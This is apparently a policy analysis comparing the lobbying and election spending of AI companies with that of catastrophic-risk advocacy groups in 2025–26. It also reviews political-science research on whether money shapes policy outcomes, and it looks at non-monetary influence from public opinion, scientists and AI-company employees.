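Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI Action told POGO in October 2026 that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability." He pointed to AI companies' lobbying and campaign donations but gave no figures. POGO noted in the same article that some companies favour more oversight.

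His claim is nearly true of reported lobbying, where risk organisations account for 2 to 4 percent of the combined total estimated below. But it is wrong about elections, where Public First accounted for 41 percent of the two main networks' combined spending by 26 October. A week before POGO's article, *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) had reported on money from the side that wants stricter rules.

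Earlier claims were vaguer and easier to defend. Transformer's *The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy* argued in 2024 that safety groups' spending "pales in comparison" to that of technology giants. It cited a Politico report of tens of millions of dollars spent opposing strict rules. The Center for AI Policy's *AI's Lobbying Surge and Public Safety* made much the same argument without giving a figure.

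Amazon, Meta, Alphabet and Microsoft each spent more than $10 million on lobbying in 2023, while the Center for AI Safety Action Fund spent $80,000, according to TIME's *Big Tech Is Dominating the AI Lobbying Frenzy in Washington* (Henshall, 2024). Together, the companies spent over $40 million, more than 500 times as much as the fund. However, the fund was a single organisation whose registration took effect only in September 2023. The same four companies spent $70.9 million in 2025, which is 20 to 46 times the estimate below for all risk organisations. This ratio is lower because the estimate covers more groups and several of them are new, not because the companies cut their lobbying.

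In *AI's bitter rivalry heads to Washington*, Pigman (2026) compared Anthropic's first $20 million gift to Public First with the $125 million that Leading the Future had raised, a ratio of about six to one. Anthropic said at the time that "vast resources" had gone to opponents of AI safety efforts. But the $125 million probably counts $50 million twice, and one donor's gift is not comparable with the total raised by a whole network. Public First later reported raising $80 million, slightly more than the $75 million that Leading the Future's main donors are known to have given.

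Claims about the number of lobbyists can also be inconsistent or too broad. Common Dreams' *Big AI is Blitzing Washington* claimed in 2026 that technology companies had 234 lobbyists for AI policy, or one for every 1.5 members of Congress. Congress has 535 members, so 234 lobbyists would be one for every 2.3. The number may be Issue One's count of 324 with two digits swapped, which would give one for every 1.7. Issue One's count also includes all of the companies' lobbyists, not just those working on AI.

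In a more careful comparison for 2025, Tanglis and O'Grady found that corporate clients hired 5,016 AI lobbyists and non-corporate clients hired 1,094, a ratio of 4.6 to one. These figures count a lobbyist once for each client, so they add up to 6,110 even though only 3,570 people lobbied on AI. The non-corporate clients include unions and universities, so the ratio of corporate lobbyists to those hired by catastrophic-risk organisations must be much higher.

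Some publishers count Anthropic as part of the industry side. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) reported that "Big AI" had given more than $180 million to super PACs and dark money groups, and named Anthropic among the donors. The Campaign Legal Center may have reached its total by adding Anthropic's $40 million to the $140 million that Leading the Future claimed to have raised. Combining them makes sense in a study of corporate money in politics, but it is misleading as a measure of opposition to AI safety rules, because the two networks disagree about those rules.

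Others have argued that the safety side is now ahead. In October 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported that Leading the Future had received no new donations in the third quarter and was in "dire straits". "Dire straits" seems too strong, since *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reported that the network finished the election with more than $20 million unspent. Gage also reported that groups favouring stricter rules had outspent the industry's super PACs by $44.4 million to $27.9 million.

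### What risk organisations spent on lobbying in 2025

The last full year with usable figures for both sides is 2025. No published total exists for risk organisations, so the table gives an estimate, in millions of dollars.

| Organisation | Low | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | 1.04 | 1.88 | Four average quarters, with and without possible double counting |
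| Future of Life Institute | 0.10 | 0.45 | Known total spread over more than four years, or all spent in 2025 |
| Center for AI Policy | 0.15 | 0.18 | Two quarters before it closed |
| Encode | 0.05 | 0.09 | One known quarter, or all three known reports |
| Three groups without totals | 0.20 | 0.90 | A guess |
| Total | 1.54 | 3.50 | |

The three groups without totals are the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the AI Policy Network and the Alliance for Secure AI. The high estimate includes $300,000 for each. For comparison, the Action Fund spent $80,000 in roughly its first four months, a rate of $240,000 a year.

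### The ratios

Each range below is the industry side's dollars or lobbyists divided by the risk side's. A number below 1 means the risk side had more.

| What is compared | Anthropic counted with industry | Anthropic left out | Anthropic counted with risk organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| All lobbying by seven companies, 2025 | 23–53 | 23–51 | 12–17 |
| Lobbying by AI-focused companies, 2025 | 3.2–7.2 | 2.3–5.2 | 1.2–1.7 |
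| Lobbying against catastrophic-risk measures, 2025 | 0.5–8.5 | 0.3–7.4 | 0.2–5.3 |
| Lobbyists who worked on AI, 2025 | 4–23 | 4–21 | 3–15 |
| Spending on candidates, 2025–26 | 0.7–3.0 | 0.6–1.7 | 0.6–1.4 |
| Money raised by the two main networks, 2025–26 | 2.9–4.5 | 1.9–3.5 | 0.9–1.8 |

**All lobbying.** Meta, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic spent $81.9 million on lobbying in 2025. That is about 23 times $3.50 million and 53 times $1.54 million. Counting Anthropic on the risk side moves its $3.1 million from the companies' total to the risk organisations' total.

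The ratio also depends on which companies are counted. *Capitol Hill Climbing* (Hillier, 2026) used a total of $71 million for eight companies, which would give a ratio between 20 and 46. The $105 million that Moore reported for eleven companies would give a ratio between 30 and 68.

Three AI-focused companies, OpenAI, Nvidia and Anthropic, together spent $11.0 million on lobbying. Counting only these companies excludes most lobbying on unrelated subjects such as social media, but it also excludes Google and Meta, which train frontier models.

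**Lobbying against catastrophic-risk measures.** The low estimate counts only Nvidia's spending on chip-export lobbying, assumed to be 20 percent of its lobbying total, or $1 million. The high estimate assumes that every company except Anthropic opposed every catastrophic-risk measure it lobbied on. It counts 10 percent of the four largest companies' lobbying spending and 55 percent of Nvidia's and OpenAI's, totaling $11.5 million. These percentages come from 2026 filings, so they are approximate for 2025.

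Without Anthropic, the midpoints of the two sides' ranges give a ratio of about 2.5 to one. The true ratio is probably in the upper half of the range. The low end holds only if Nvidia was the only opponent, and the calculation omits the US Chamber of Commerce and Andreessen Horowitz. Congressional staff and advocates also told TIME that companies that publicly supported regulation tended to ask for light, voluntary rules in private.

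Searching the filings for particular subjects may not narrow the range much. In *Feeling the Elephant*, Hillier searched for lobbying on federal preemption of state AI laws and found that nearly all the matching filings were irrelevant. Most of the earlier ones concerned financial institutions.

**Lobbyists.** Tanglis and O'Grady's counts of AI lobbyists for Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Google and Nvidia add up to 239, with some people counted more than once because they worked for more than one company. OpenAI and Anthropic are not on their list of the largest employers, which ends at 28 lobbyists, so the calculation assumes that each had between 5 and 28.

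The number for risk organisations is a rougher estimate. The Center for AI Policy reported about $30,000 in lobbying spending per quarter for each of its three lobbyists. At that rate, the field's total spending would pay for 13 to 30 people. The calculation uses 56 as the upper limit because Green-Lowe counted about that many advocates in 2025, many of whom probably never registered.

In a headcount, a full-time advocate also counts the same as an outside lobbyist with several other clients. AI lobbyists averaged 1.7 AI clients each in 2025, and presumably had other clients on different subjects.

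Sledge found that Leading the Future had spent 1.4 times as much on candidates as Public First by 26 October. Gage's figures, which run to 6 November and include other groups, give a ratio of 0.6. Some of those groups, such as Guardrails Alliance, care more about who controls AI than about catastrophe, so the ratio for catastrophic-risk advocates alone would be higher.

The two sources also give inconsistent figures for the industry. Sledge reported $34.8 million for Leading the Future alone, while Gage later reported $27.9 million for the whole industry side. A later total should not be smaller, so Gage's source must have omitted some spending or classified it differently.

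Anthropic's share of this election money is hard to determine. If Public First kept to the condition on the company's gifts, none of Anthropic's own money went to candidates. However, Dario Amodei personally gave the network $1 million, and Anthropic researchers gave to its super PACs, according to Gage. Counting only Amodei's gift as Anthropic's gives the lower limits and changes the figures little. The upper limits in the first two columns come from counting all of Public First's $24.4 million as Anthropic's, because the company's gifts may have freed other donors' money for elections. That leaves about $20 million from other groups on the risk side.

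**Money raised.** Leading the Future raised between $75 million and $140 million, the higher figure being its own claim. Public First raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. These totals include money for issue advertising and money the networks had not yet spent.

### Comparing lobbying with a whole budget

Comparing one organization's lobbying with another's total spending can reverse the result. In 2024, OpenAI spent about $1.8 million on lobbying and Americans for Responsible Innovation spent about $690,000, so OpenAI outspent the nonprofit by 2.6 to one. But the nonprofit's total spending that year was $2.59 million, and comparing that with OpenAI's lobbying makes the nonprofit appear to have outspent OpenAI by 1.4 to one.

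The error would be similar for most of the field, where researchers outnumber advocates by roughly three to one.

People also make the opposite mistake of comparing a nonprofit's lobbying with a company's entire finances. A commenter on Green-Lowe's *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now* (2025) doubted that advocates could out-lobby an industry that would soon raise hundreds of billions of dollars. The commenter was right that companies could spend far more on lobbying if they felt threatened. But most of that capital will pay for chips, data centres and staff, so a ratio based on it would be in the tens of thousands and would not measure actual lobbying.

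### How much depends on Anthropic

Leaving Anthropic out barely changes the ratio for all lobbying, because it accounts for less than 4 percent of the seven companies' total. Counting it with the risk organisations instead cuts the ratio by about half to two-thirds, because its $3.1 million is about as much as those organisations spent together, and possibly twice as much.

Counting all of Anthropic's lobbying as safety advocacy overstates the risk side, because some of it concerned defence contracts and health care. Moving only the 20 to 55 percent that concerned catastrophic-risk measures to the risk side gives a ratio between 15 and 37.

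The companies report more lobbying money and employ more lobbyists than the risk organisations, however Anthropic is classified. Their lead is at least 12 to 1 in total lobbying money and about 3 to 1 in lobbyists, but it could be as small as 1.2 to 1 if only the AI-focused companies are counted. This is good evidence that the industry has more capacity to lobby, but much weaker evidence about how hard it fights catastrophic-risk measures, because most of the companies' lobbying concerns other subjects.

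The industry is not clearly ahead in every comparison. Either side could be ahead in spending on candidates or in lobbying for and against catastrophic-risk measures, even if Anthropic is counted as part of the industry. In money raised, Leading the Future is clearly ahead if Anthropic's gifts are excluded, but the two networks may be about equal if they are included.

The risk side has a measurable share of the money by every ratio in the table, so Steinhauser's "all" is an exaggeration. No other conclusion holds for every ratio.

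## What research finds about money and policy outcomes

The five fights over AI safety laws are too few, and too closely linked, to show how much money matters. Political scientists have studied lobbying and campaign contributions in much larger samples, nearly all on other subjects. They find that the richer side wins less often than most people expect. Lobbying can still shift the odds, and it seems to work better for blocking change than for achieving it.

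### Ninety-eight issues over four years

Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009), in *Lobbying and Policy Change*, followed 98 federal issues for about four years each, starting between 1999 and 2002. They wanted a sample of lobbyists' ordinary work because scandals and famous bills give a distorted picture. They drew organisations from lobbying disclosure reports, with more active ones more likely to be chosen, and asked an in-house lobbyist at each which issue they had worked on most recently. The answers ranged from trade with China to Medicaid payments for social workers in nursing homes.

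After more than 300 interviews, the team sorted the main participants into 214 sides. Each side consisted of everyone who wanted the same outcome on an issue, whether or not they worked together. About 40 percent of the participants were government officials, including members of Congress.

Baumgartner and colleagues found that the side with more resources got what it wanted on 45 to 56 percent of issues, depending on which resource they compared. They argued that if money bought influence, that side would win closer to 80 percent of the time, or at least 60 percent.

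The data rule out the richer side winning 80 percent of the time, but not 60 percent. In *Does Money Buy Power?*, an earlier paper from the same project, Leech, Baumgartner and colleagues (2007) explained that they had to leave 33 of the 98 issues out of this comparison, in many cases because there was no active conflict. With 65 issues or fewer, the margin of error is at least 12 points, so if the richer side won 56 percent of the time in the sample, its true rate could easily be 60 percent or more.

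Most proposals failed, regardless of which side had more money. Policy had not changed on almost 70 percent of issues after two years, or on about 60 percent after four years. One proposal would have abolished a 3 percent tax on phone bills that Congress had introduced in 1898 to help pay for the war with Spain. Nearly 100 groups supported abolishing the tax, nobody organised against it, and the House passed the bill in 2000 with two votes against. Senate leaders had other priorities, and by the next Congress the budget surplus that would have paid for the change was gone.

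The effect of resources was clearer when the team compared each side's resources with its opponents' and controlled for other influences. The table gives the estimated chances of success after two years.

| Situation | Defenders keep existing policy | Challengers change it |
|---|---|---|
| Side is weak in resources compared with its opponents (20th percentile) | 76% | 17% |
| Side is strong in resources compared with its opponents (80th percentile) | 94% | 32% |
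| Administration does not actively oppose the side | 88% | 24% |
| Administration actively opposes the side | 29% | 6% |

More resources cut the defenders' risk of losing from 24 percent to 6 percent and nearly doubled the challengers' chances of winning, but even well-funded challengers usually failed. After four years, the effect was weaker for defenders and no longer statistically significant for challengers. Opposition from the president's administration made a bigger difference than money, although the administration took an active position on only about a third of the issues.

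One side had far more resources than the other on only 19 of the 98 issues. Defenders of existing policy with such an advantage won six times out of seven. Challengers with one got a policy change five times out of twelve, or 42 percent, which is about the rate across all the issues. The samples are small, but they suggest that money is more useful for protecting a policy than for replacing it.

### Why spending and winning can look unrelated

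Comparing spending with results can hide the effect of lobbying, because companies spend most when they are likely to lose. Suppose a company ignores a bill that has a 10 percent chance of passing and spends $10 million fighting another, reducing that bill's chance from 60 percent to 40 percent. The lobbying worked, but the bill the company fought is still four times as likely to pass as the one it ignored.

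Opponents also react to each other. In Baumgartner and colleagues' sample, when one side of an issue had more resources, the other side tended to have more too, with correlations of 0.40 to 0.44. If both sides spend heavily and cancel each other out, money will appear to have no effect, even though a side that stopped spending might lose.

Alliances between rich and poor groups make the effect of money even harder to isolate. One issue in the sample was whether to allow generic AIDS drugs for Africa without a licensing fee to the original manufacturer. The drug companies' trade association, one of the strongest lobbies in Washington, opposed this. ACT UP, an activist group with no lobbyists and apparently no paid staff, supported it. The drug companies' side was still richer overall, but by much less than the gap between these two groups, because ACT UP had many allies and the trade association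 had few.

Comparing Meta with a single AI risk nonprofit could mislead in the same way, because unions, child-safety groups and sympathetic legislators have sometimes wanted the same outcome as the nonprofit.

### Energy policy and the Waxman-Markey climate bill

Kang (2015), in *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, tried to address these problems by modelling how companies decide what to spend on lobbying, and applied the model to all federal energy legislation in the 2007–2008 Congress. Lobbying spending had a statistically significant but very small effect on whether a policy became law. According to the London School of Economics, lobbying was associated with only a 0.05 percent greater chance of success. Even so, Kang estimated that companies earned an average return of more than 130 percent on their lobbying spending.

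Both results can be true because the stakes are so large. If a policy is worth $1 billion to a group of companies, raising its chance by 0.05 percentage points is worth $500,000 to them. They could spend $217,000 lobbying for it and make an expected return of 130 percent. Heavy lobbying is therefore good evidence that a company has a lot at stake, but does not show that it expects to decide the outcome.

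Lobbying had a much larger estimated effect on the Waxman-Markey bill of 2009, which would have capped US greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade permits. The bill passed the House but failed in the Senate. Companies spent more than $700 million lobbying for or against it, according to the University of Chicago's *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value*.

In *The Social Cost of Lobbying over Climate Policy*, Meng and Rode (2019) forecast how the bill would affect the value of each publicly listed company and compared this with the company's lobbying. Companies that expected to lose money lobbied more effectively than those that expected to gain. Using a model of how the two groups competed, Meng and Rode calculated that lobbying as a whole lowered the bill's chance of becoming law by 13 percentage points, from 55 to 42 percent according to Big Think's *Study quantifies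 the effects of political lobbying on climate policy*.

They put the expected cost to society at $60 billion, which implies that they valued the bill at about $460 billion ($60 billion divided by 13 percent).

This is the best evidence here that lobbying can seriously damage a major bill, but it is a model-dependent estimate for one bill. The bill also faced other obstacles. *Political lobbying and climate policy*, Meng's post for emLab, a research group at the University of California, Santa Barbara, lists the usual explanations for its failure: Democrats lost their filibuster-proof Senate majority after Ted Kennedy died, President Obama put health care first, and the Tea Party movement was growing.

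Meng and Rode's 13 points and Kang's 0.05 percent measure different things. Kang looked at a whole Congress's energy policies, many of them presumably obscure, while Meng and Rode estimated the combined effect of all the lobbying on a single bill that would have changed the whole economy. A typical dollar of lobbying may have almost no effect while hundreds of millions of dollars spent on one close vote have a substantial one. emLab also reports diminishing returns for both supporters and opponents, so the first million dollars would matter more than the hundredth.

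### What campaign contributions buy

Contributions are even harder to study than lobbying, because donors usually give to politicians who already agree with them. A senator from an oil state may take money from oil companies and vote for bills they support, but she might have voted that way anyway because her constituents work in the industry.

Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder (2003), in *Why Is There So Little Money in Politics?*, found that only one in four earlier studies supported the idea that contributions buy legislators' votes. Their own analysis found little relationship between money and votes after controlling for fixed differences between legislators and between constituencies. They also noted that most campaign money came from individuals and that richer people gave more. Contributions had probably fallen as a share of the economy over the previous century. They concluded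 that people give mainly to take part in politics, and spend money on it much as they do on other things they enjoy.

That conclusion applies better to small donors than to today's AI networks. The paper came out seven years before super PACs existed, when nobody could give $25 million to a committee that punishes candidates over a single issue. Studies of votes also miss influence at earlier stages of a bill, such as a contribution that persuades a committee chair not to schedule a hearing.

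There is much stronger evidence that contributions buy access. In *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, Kalla and Broockman described an experiment with CREDO, an activist organisation. CREDO asked 191 congressional offices to meet with some of its members who lived in the district and had given to campaigns. It told a randomly chosen group of the offices that the visitors were donors, so differences between the offices cannot easily explain the result.

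Only 2.4 percent of offices that did not know about the donations offered a meeting with the member of Congress or the chief of staff, according to Election Law Blog. Offices that knew offered one several times as often. The exact multiple is uncertain because 2.4 percent of fewer than 191 offices is at most four, but the difference was too large to plausibly be due to chance.

The visitors were ordinary people, not rich donors whom the staff already knew. Kalla and Broockman inferred that big donors get access far more easily, which seems likely, though they did not test it. They also warned, in remarks that ThinkProgress reported, that offices might prefer donors for reasons other than money, such as expecting them to be better informed or more likely to vote. A meeting is also only an opportunity to persuade someone, and the experiment did not track what the offices did afterwards.

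### The dispute over Gilens and Page

The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page reached a much bleaker conclusion in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). As they later restated their main finding on Election Law Blog, economic elites and interest groups can shape policy, while less well-off Americans have essentially no influence. They used opinion polls on 1,779 proposed policies from 1981 to 2002, checked whether each became law within four years, and compared the outcomes with the views of different income groups and the positions of 43 prominent interest groups.

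Critics have mostly disputed the finding about ordinary citizens. Bashir (2015), in *Testing Inferences about American Politics*, pointed out that rich and average Americans wanted largely the same things, so it is very hard to tell whose wishes the government was following.

In earlier work, Gilens had tried to separate the groups by looking only at policies on which their support differed by more than 10 percentage points. Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, pointed out that this can produce Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within each of two subsets of the data disappears when a researcher combines them.

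An invented example shows how:

| Type of policy | Support among poor people | Share that become law |
|---|---|---|
| Rich people like it more | 30% | 35% |
| Rich people like it more | 50% | 45% |
| Poor people like it more | 50% | 25% |
| Poor people like it more | 70% | 35% |

Within each type, a policy with 20 points more support among poor people is 10 points more likely to become law. But if the two types are equally common, combining them shows 35 percent of policies becoming law at every level of support, so poor people seem to have no influence. Enns found this pattern in Gilens's data.

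Gilens and Page also used a statistical model of all the policies together. Enns showed that its results depend heavily on an assumption about errors in the polling data. He did not prove that rich and poor have equal influence, because the views of the 50th and 90th income percentiles have a correlation of 0.94, which makes their effects too hard to separate. The data also reveal little about the influence of billionaires, since Gilens's "affluent" group had a family income of about $155,000 in 2022 terms, which two schoolteachers might earn together.

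The finding about business groups has held up better. Their positions were almost unrelated to public opinion, so Enns could estimate the effect of each separately, and each predicted which policies became law. He estimated that the odds of a policy passing were about 11 times higher when business groups were most in favour than when they were most against it, compared with about three times higher for unions and membership groups. These estimates are based on the positions groups took, not what they spent, and a group may support a policy partly because it expects the policy to pass.

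It is also hard to reconcile with Baumgartner and colleagues' result. Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) suggested that a few well-established groups have influence while the total resources on each side cancel out. That would make the two studies consistent, but Baumgartner and colleagues had tested a similar idea. They found that a side was no more likely to win when it included groups from *Fortune* magazine's list of the 25 most powerful lobbies. On 17 issues, groups from the list were on opposite sides.

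### Helping allies, using connections and controlling the agenda

Much lobbying helps politicians who already agree with the lobby group, rather than changing their minds. Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff called this a "legislative subsidy" in 2006. A member of Congress cares about many subjects and has few staff. A lobby group can supply research, draft text and lists of persuadable colleagues, so the member can do more on that group's issue.

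Leech and colleagues give the example of an outside group that counted 131 House members firmly for its policy, 223 firmly against and 81 in between. The group gave the list to friendly members, who then approached their undecided colleagues. On this account, money buys effort from allies, and a study of whether lobbying converts opponents would miss that effect. An organisation with no allies in Congress would get little from the same budget.

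Money can also influence policy through connections. Marianne Bertrand, Matilde Bombardini and Francesco Trebbi found that lobbyists tend to switch subjects when the politicians they know move to different committees, which suggests that clients pay for relationships at least as much as for expertise. *The Market for Political Influence* cites research showing that former officials who become lobbyists earn a premium that disappears when the politician they worked for leaves office. This fits the earlier finding that a lobbying firm's revenue rises when a former congressional official joins it. Richer organisations can buy more connections, but a nonprofit can also gain them by hiring one well-known former staff member.

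Lobbying may have its greatest effect before a proposal exists. Kang (2015) noted that the mere presence of well-equipped interest groups in Washington might keep some policies off the congressional agenda, but her energy study could not measure this because it started from bills. Baumgartner and colleagues started earlier, with the issues lobbyists were working on, but they would still have missed an idea that everyone considered hopeless. According to a Cato Institute review of their book, they argued that money secures a place in policymaking and that issues of concern to the poor are absent from the agenda.

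Existing policy may be the result of past lobbying. An industry that won a favourable law 20 years ago can now appear to be merely defending the status quo, and winning without spending much. Studies of current policy fights will then understate what its money has achieved.

### What carries over to AI safety

The advantage of existing policy very probably applies to AI. It helps the companies when they oppose a new federal safety law, but works against them when they ask Congress to override state laws. They have repeatedly failed to get this preemption, as Baumgartner and colleagues' results would predict. The advocates now have the same advantage in the three states that have passed frontier safety laws.

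The president's position should matter in AI policy too, at least in Washington. In the 98-issue study, significant change followed within two years on seven of the 12 issues where the administration pushed for it. Trump's support for preemption therefore matters more than any company's lobbying budget, though it has not yet been enough.

The two sides' resources may not cancel out in AI policy. They were fairly even on most issues in the 1999–2002 sample, but the seven large companies spend at least 12 times as much on lobbying as catastrophic-risk organisations do. Much of the companies' spending concerns other subjects, and the organisations' allies may close some of the gap. If a large gap remains, the relevant precedents are the 19 issues in the sample with lopsided resources, which are too few to support a confident prediction.

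Small groups seem to have more influence than their budgets suggest. Leech and colleagues found that citizens' groups, which lobby for a cause rather than a trade or profession, made up about 14 percent of registered lobbying organisations but 26 percent of the important participants on the issues they studied. Business won nine times out of 16 against coalitions that included citizens' groups, compared with nine out of 11 against unions. AI risk nonprofits are citizens' groups in this sense, but most of the citizens' groups in the study were older, and some had large memberships, which the AI groups lack.

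AI is also newer and more technical than most of the issues in these studies. Lobbyists had already worked for at least two years on two-thirds of the issues Baumgartner and colleagues studied. On a new subject, few legislators have fixed views or expert staff, so help with research and drafting probably matters more. Early laws can also set the terms for later ones, as California's did for New York and Illinois. Both effects favour whoever can supply credible experts. The companies have more of them, but the advocates' large share of researchers may be more useful here than in an old dispute over taxes.

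Growing public attention does not clearly favour either side. Baumgartner and colleagues found almost no relationship between how much attention an issue received and whether policy changed. Although attention may bring the advocates more allies, it also draws more money to their opponents.

The Waxman-Markey climate bill may be the closest parallel to a strict federal AI safety bill, since a few companies would expect large losses from the AI bill and would fight it hard. Meng and Rode suggested that legislators could have improved the climate bill's chances by giving free permits to carefully chosen companies. Exempting smaller developers, as the state AI laws do, could similarly reduce opposition.

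No known study has estimated how much lobbying changes an AI bill's chance of passing. Federal lobbying reports don't break down spending by bill, which makes such a study difficult. Meng and Rode's method also needs a share price for each company, so it would work better for Nvidia or Meta than for a privately held developer.

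## Influence that does not depend on money

Catastrophic-risk advocates have far less lobbying money than the companies, but legislators also listen to people other than lobbyists. Voters can remove legislators from office, scientists can tell them whether a danger is real, and employees can contradict their own company's lobbyists. Advocates can also ask legislators for meetings at very little cost.

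### Public opinion

Legislators have most reason to follow public opinion when voters care enough about an issue to vote on it. Most Americans have wanted slower AI development for years. In July 2023, 72 percent of voters wanted to slow it down and 86 percent believed AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe, according to Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023). The think tank behind that poll favours caution, but other pollsters have since found similar results. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found in February that 63 percent thought AI was advancing too quickly. In October, an AP-NORC poll put the share at 64 percent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

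Congress passed no safety law for frontier developers in those three years, so majority support evidently does little by itself.

People came to care more about AI in 2026. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people to choose the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on. The share choosing AI rose from 7 percent in December 2025 to 11 percent in August 2026, 16 percent in September and 21 percent in October. Inflation was still far ahead at 61 percent. In Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), 44 percent of voters called AI very important to their vote, which placed it eleventh of 16 issues.

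The share was higher in November exit polls. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* reported that 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decisions. That wording covers both subjects, but CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) described what appears to be the same result as a finding about data centres alone.

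Opposition to data centres has little to do with catastrophic risk. In an August survey described in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), 65 percent of Americans opposed having a data centre in their community. Asked to explain in their own words, 28 percent mentioned the environment, 15 percent their quality of life and 10 percent utility costs. Another 13 percent expressed broad distrust of AI or the industry, the only listed reason close to a safety concern. Jobs are a separate worry. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) found that 71 percent expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years.

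People say they fear a catastrophe when pollsters ask about it directly. About eight in ten told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and roughly as many said the same about protecting workers. Most respondents in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. Navigator's result is harder to interpret because its most common concern, "safety and security", chosen by 44 percent, covered everyday scams as well as threats to humanity.

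### Whether voters punish candidates for AI money

Data for Progress and the advocacy group Guardrails Action polled more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio, and the results suggest that AI industry money can hurt a candidate. About three-quarters of respondents, including about three in five Republicans, said they would be less likely to support someone funded by AI companies' super PACs, according to Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic* (2026).

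Guardrails Action wants candidates to refuse this money, so it had an interest in the answer. The question also gave voters information that most of them would not have had when they voted. In April, only 9 percent of Americans had heard of Leading the Future, while 48 percent had heard of the National Rifle Association, according to Newsmax's *Poll* (2026). AI money probably loses a candidate votes only if an opponent advertises it, as Annie Andrews did in South Carolina.

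The best evidence that public opinion had an effect is the drop in the networks' spending. By late October, Leading the Future and Public First had spent about 70 percent less on the general election than on the primaries, even excluding Alex Bores's race. Campaign finance observers told Sledge that the networks had realised how unpopular AI had become. This is plausible, but Leading the Future had also lost a large gift, and a group that mainly wants grateful incumbents has little reason to spend in close races anyway.

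There is less evidence that polls influence individual legislators. In June the Tech Oversight Project (2026), an advocacy group, published a survey of Representative Jay Obernolte's California district. It found that 56 percent of respondents opposed his efforts to weaken the state's catastrophic-risk laws, and 43 percent said they would be less likely to support a candidate who did so. In July Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would replace those laws.

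### Scientists

Most legislators cannot judge for themselves whether an AI system might escape human control, so they need someone whose judgment they trust. An expert with no product to sell also gives them political cover. When Navigator asked people to choose up to three groups they most trusted to regulate AI, 48 percent chose independent experts and 21 percent chose AI companies.

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work underlying modern AI, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about its dangers. On 16 September 2026, he privately briefed members of Congress at Senator Bernie Sanders's invitation. The other announced speakers were Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face breach (Stan, *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, 2026). When asked how long Congress had to act, Hinton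 told reporters, "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year" (NDTV Profit, *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act*, 2026).

Some attendees repeated the warning. Senator Elizabeth Warren said these were the last few minutes in which people could keep meaningful control of AI agents, and Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana argued that even a 1 percent chance of disaster was worth taking seriously. But Kennedy was the only Republican who came, although Sanders had invited both parties, according to SBS News' *'AI 대부' 힌턴 "안전장치 안 만들면 아마 1년 내 통제력 상실* (2026), which cited NBC News. Warren and Sanders had long criticized large technology companies, so the briefing may have changed how urgently they spoke more than what they believed.

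Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, testified to a Senate subcommittee in 2023 and chairs the International AI Safety Report, in which about 100 experts review the evidence on AI risks to inform governments. The report makes no policy recommendations. Legislators' staff can cite it without relying on a company or a campaign group, but it is hard to point to a US law that resulted from it.

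The experts whose recommendations became the basis of California's SB 53 are a clearer case of influence. Governor Newsom had asked for their advice, so they did not have to persuade him as outsiders, though he could have ignored what they recommended. They gave him and the legislature a version of the policy that both could defend.

### Employees and former employees

Warnings from inside a company are harder to dismiss than warnings from outside. An employee has seen how the company works, and one who resigns in protest gives up a well-paid job.

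After two Anthropic researchers warned in September 2026 that AI could lead to human extinction, a growing number of US lawmakers called for new rules, according to BNN Bloomberg's *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn* (2026). Senior figures in the field backed the warning. In *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, Chivers (2026) reported that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

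Jacob Coxon, who had left Anthropic, told the New York City Council on 5 October that humanity would more likely than not lose control of AI on the current path. Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, and Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, also testified. The council put executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta under oath at the same hearing, and Speaker Julie Menin concluded that none of them could quantify the risk of a cataclysm. She said that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had agreed to appear only after the council threatened to subpoena them, according to Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own* (2026). Elon Musk's SpaceXAI did not appear even after a subpoena.

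A hearing like this puts companies' answers on the record, where later legislators and courts can use them. It does not by itself produce a rule. The council could threaten a subpoena because of its legal powers, not because of the former employees.

Staff who stay can also act together. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The Los Angeles Times reported that by October the leaders of some frontier developers were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up. The letter may have contributed, but the Hugging Face breach and the September resignations happened in the same months, so nobody can say how much. The signatures also don't show what most staff think, because the companies employ many times that number of people.

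OpenAI employees have had an effect that is easier to measure. Greg Brockman dropped his second $25 million gift to Leading the Future after they objected. The gift was nearly ten times what Americans for Responsible Innovation spent in 2024. The employees spent no money, though they took some risk with their careers.

### ControlAI's meetings with UK parliamentarians

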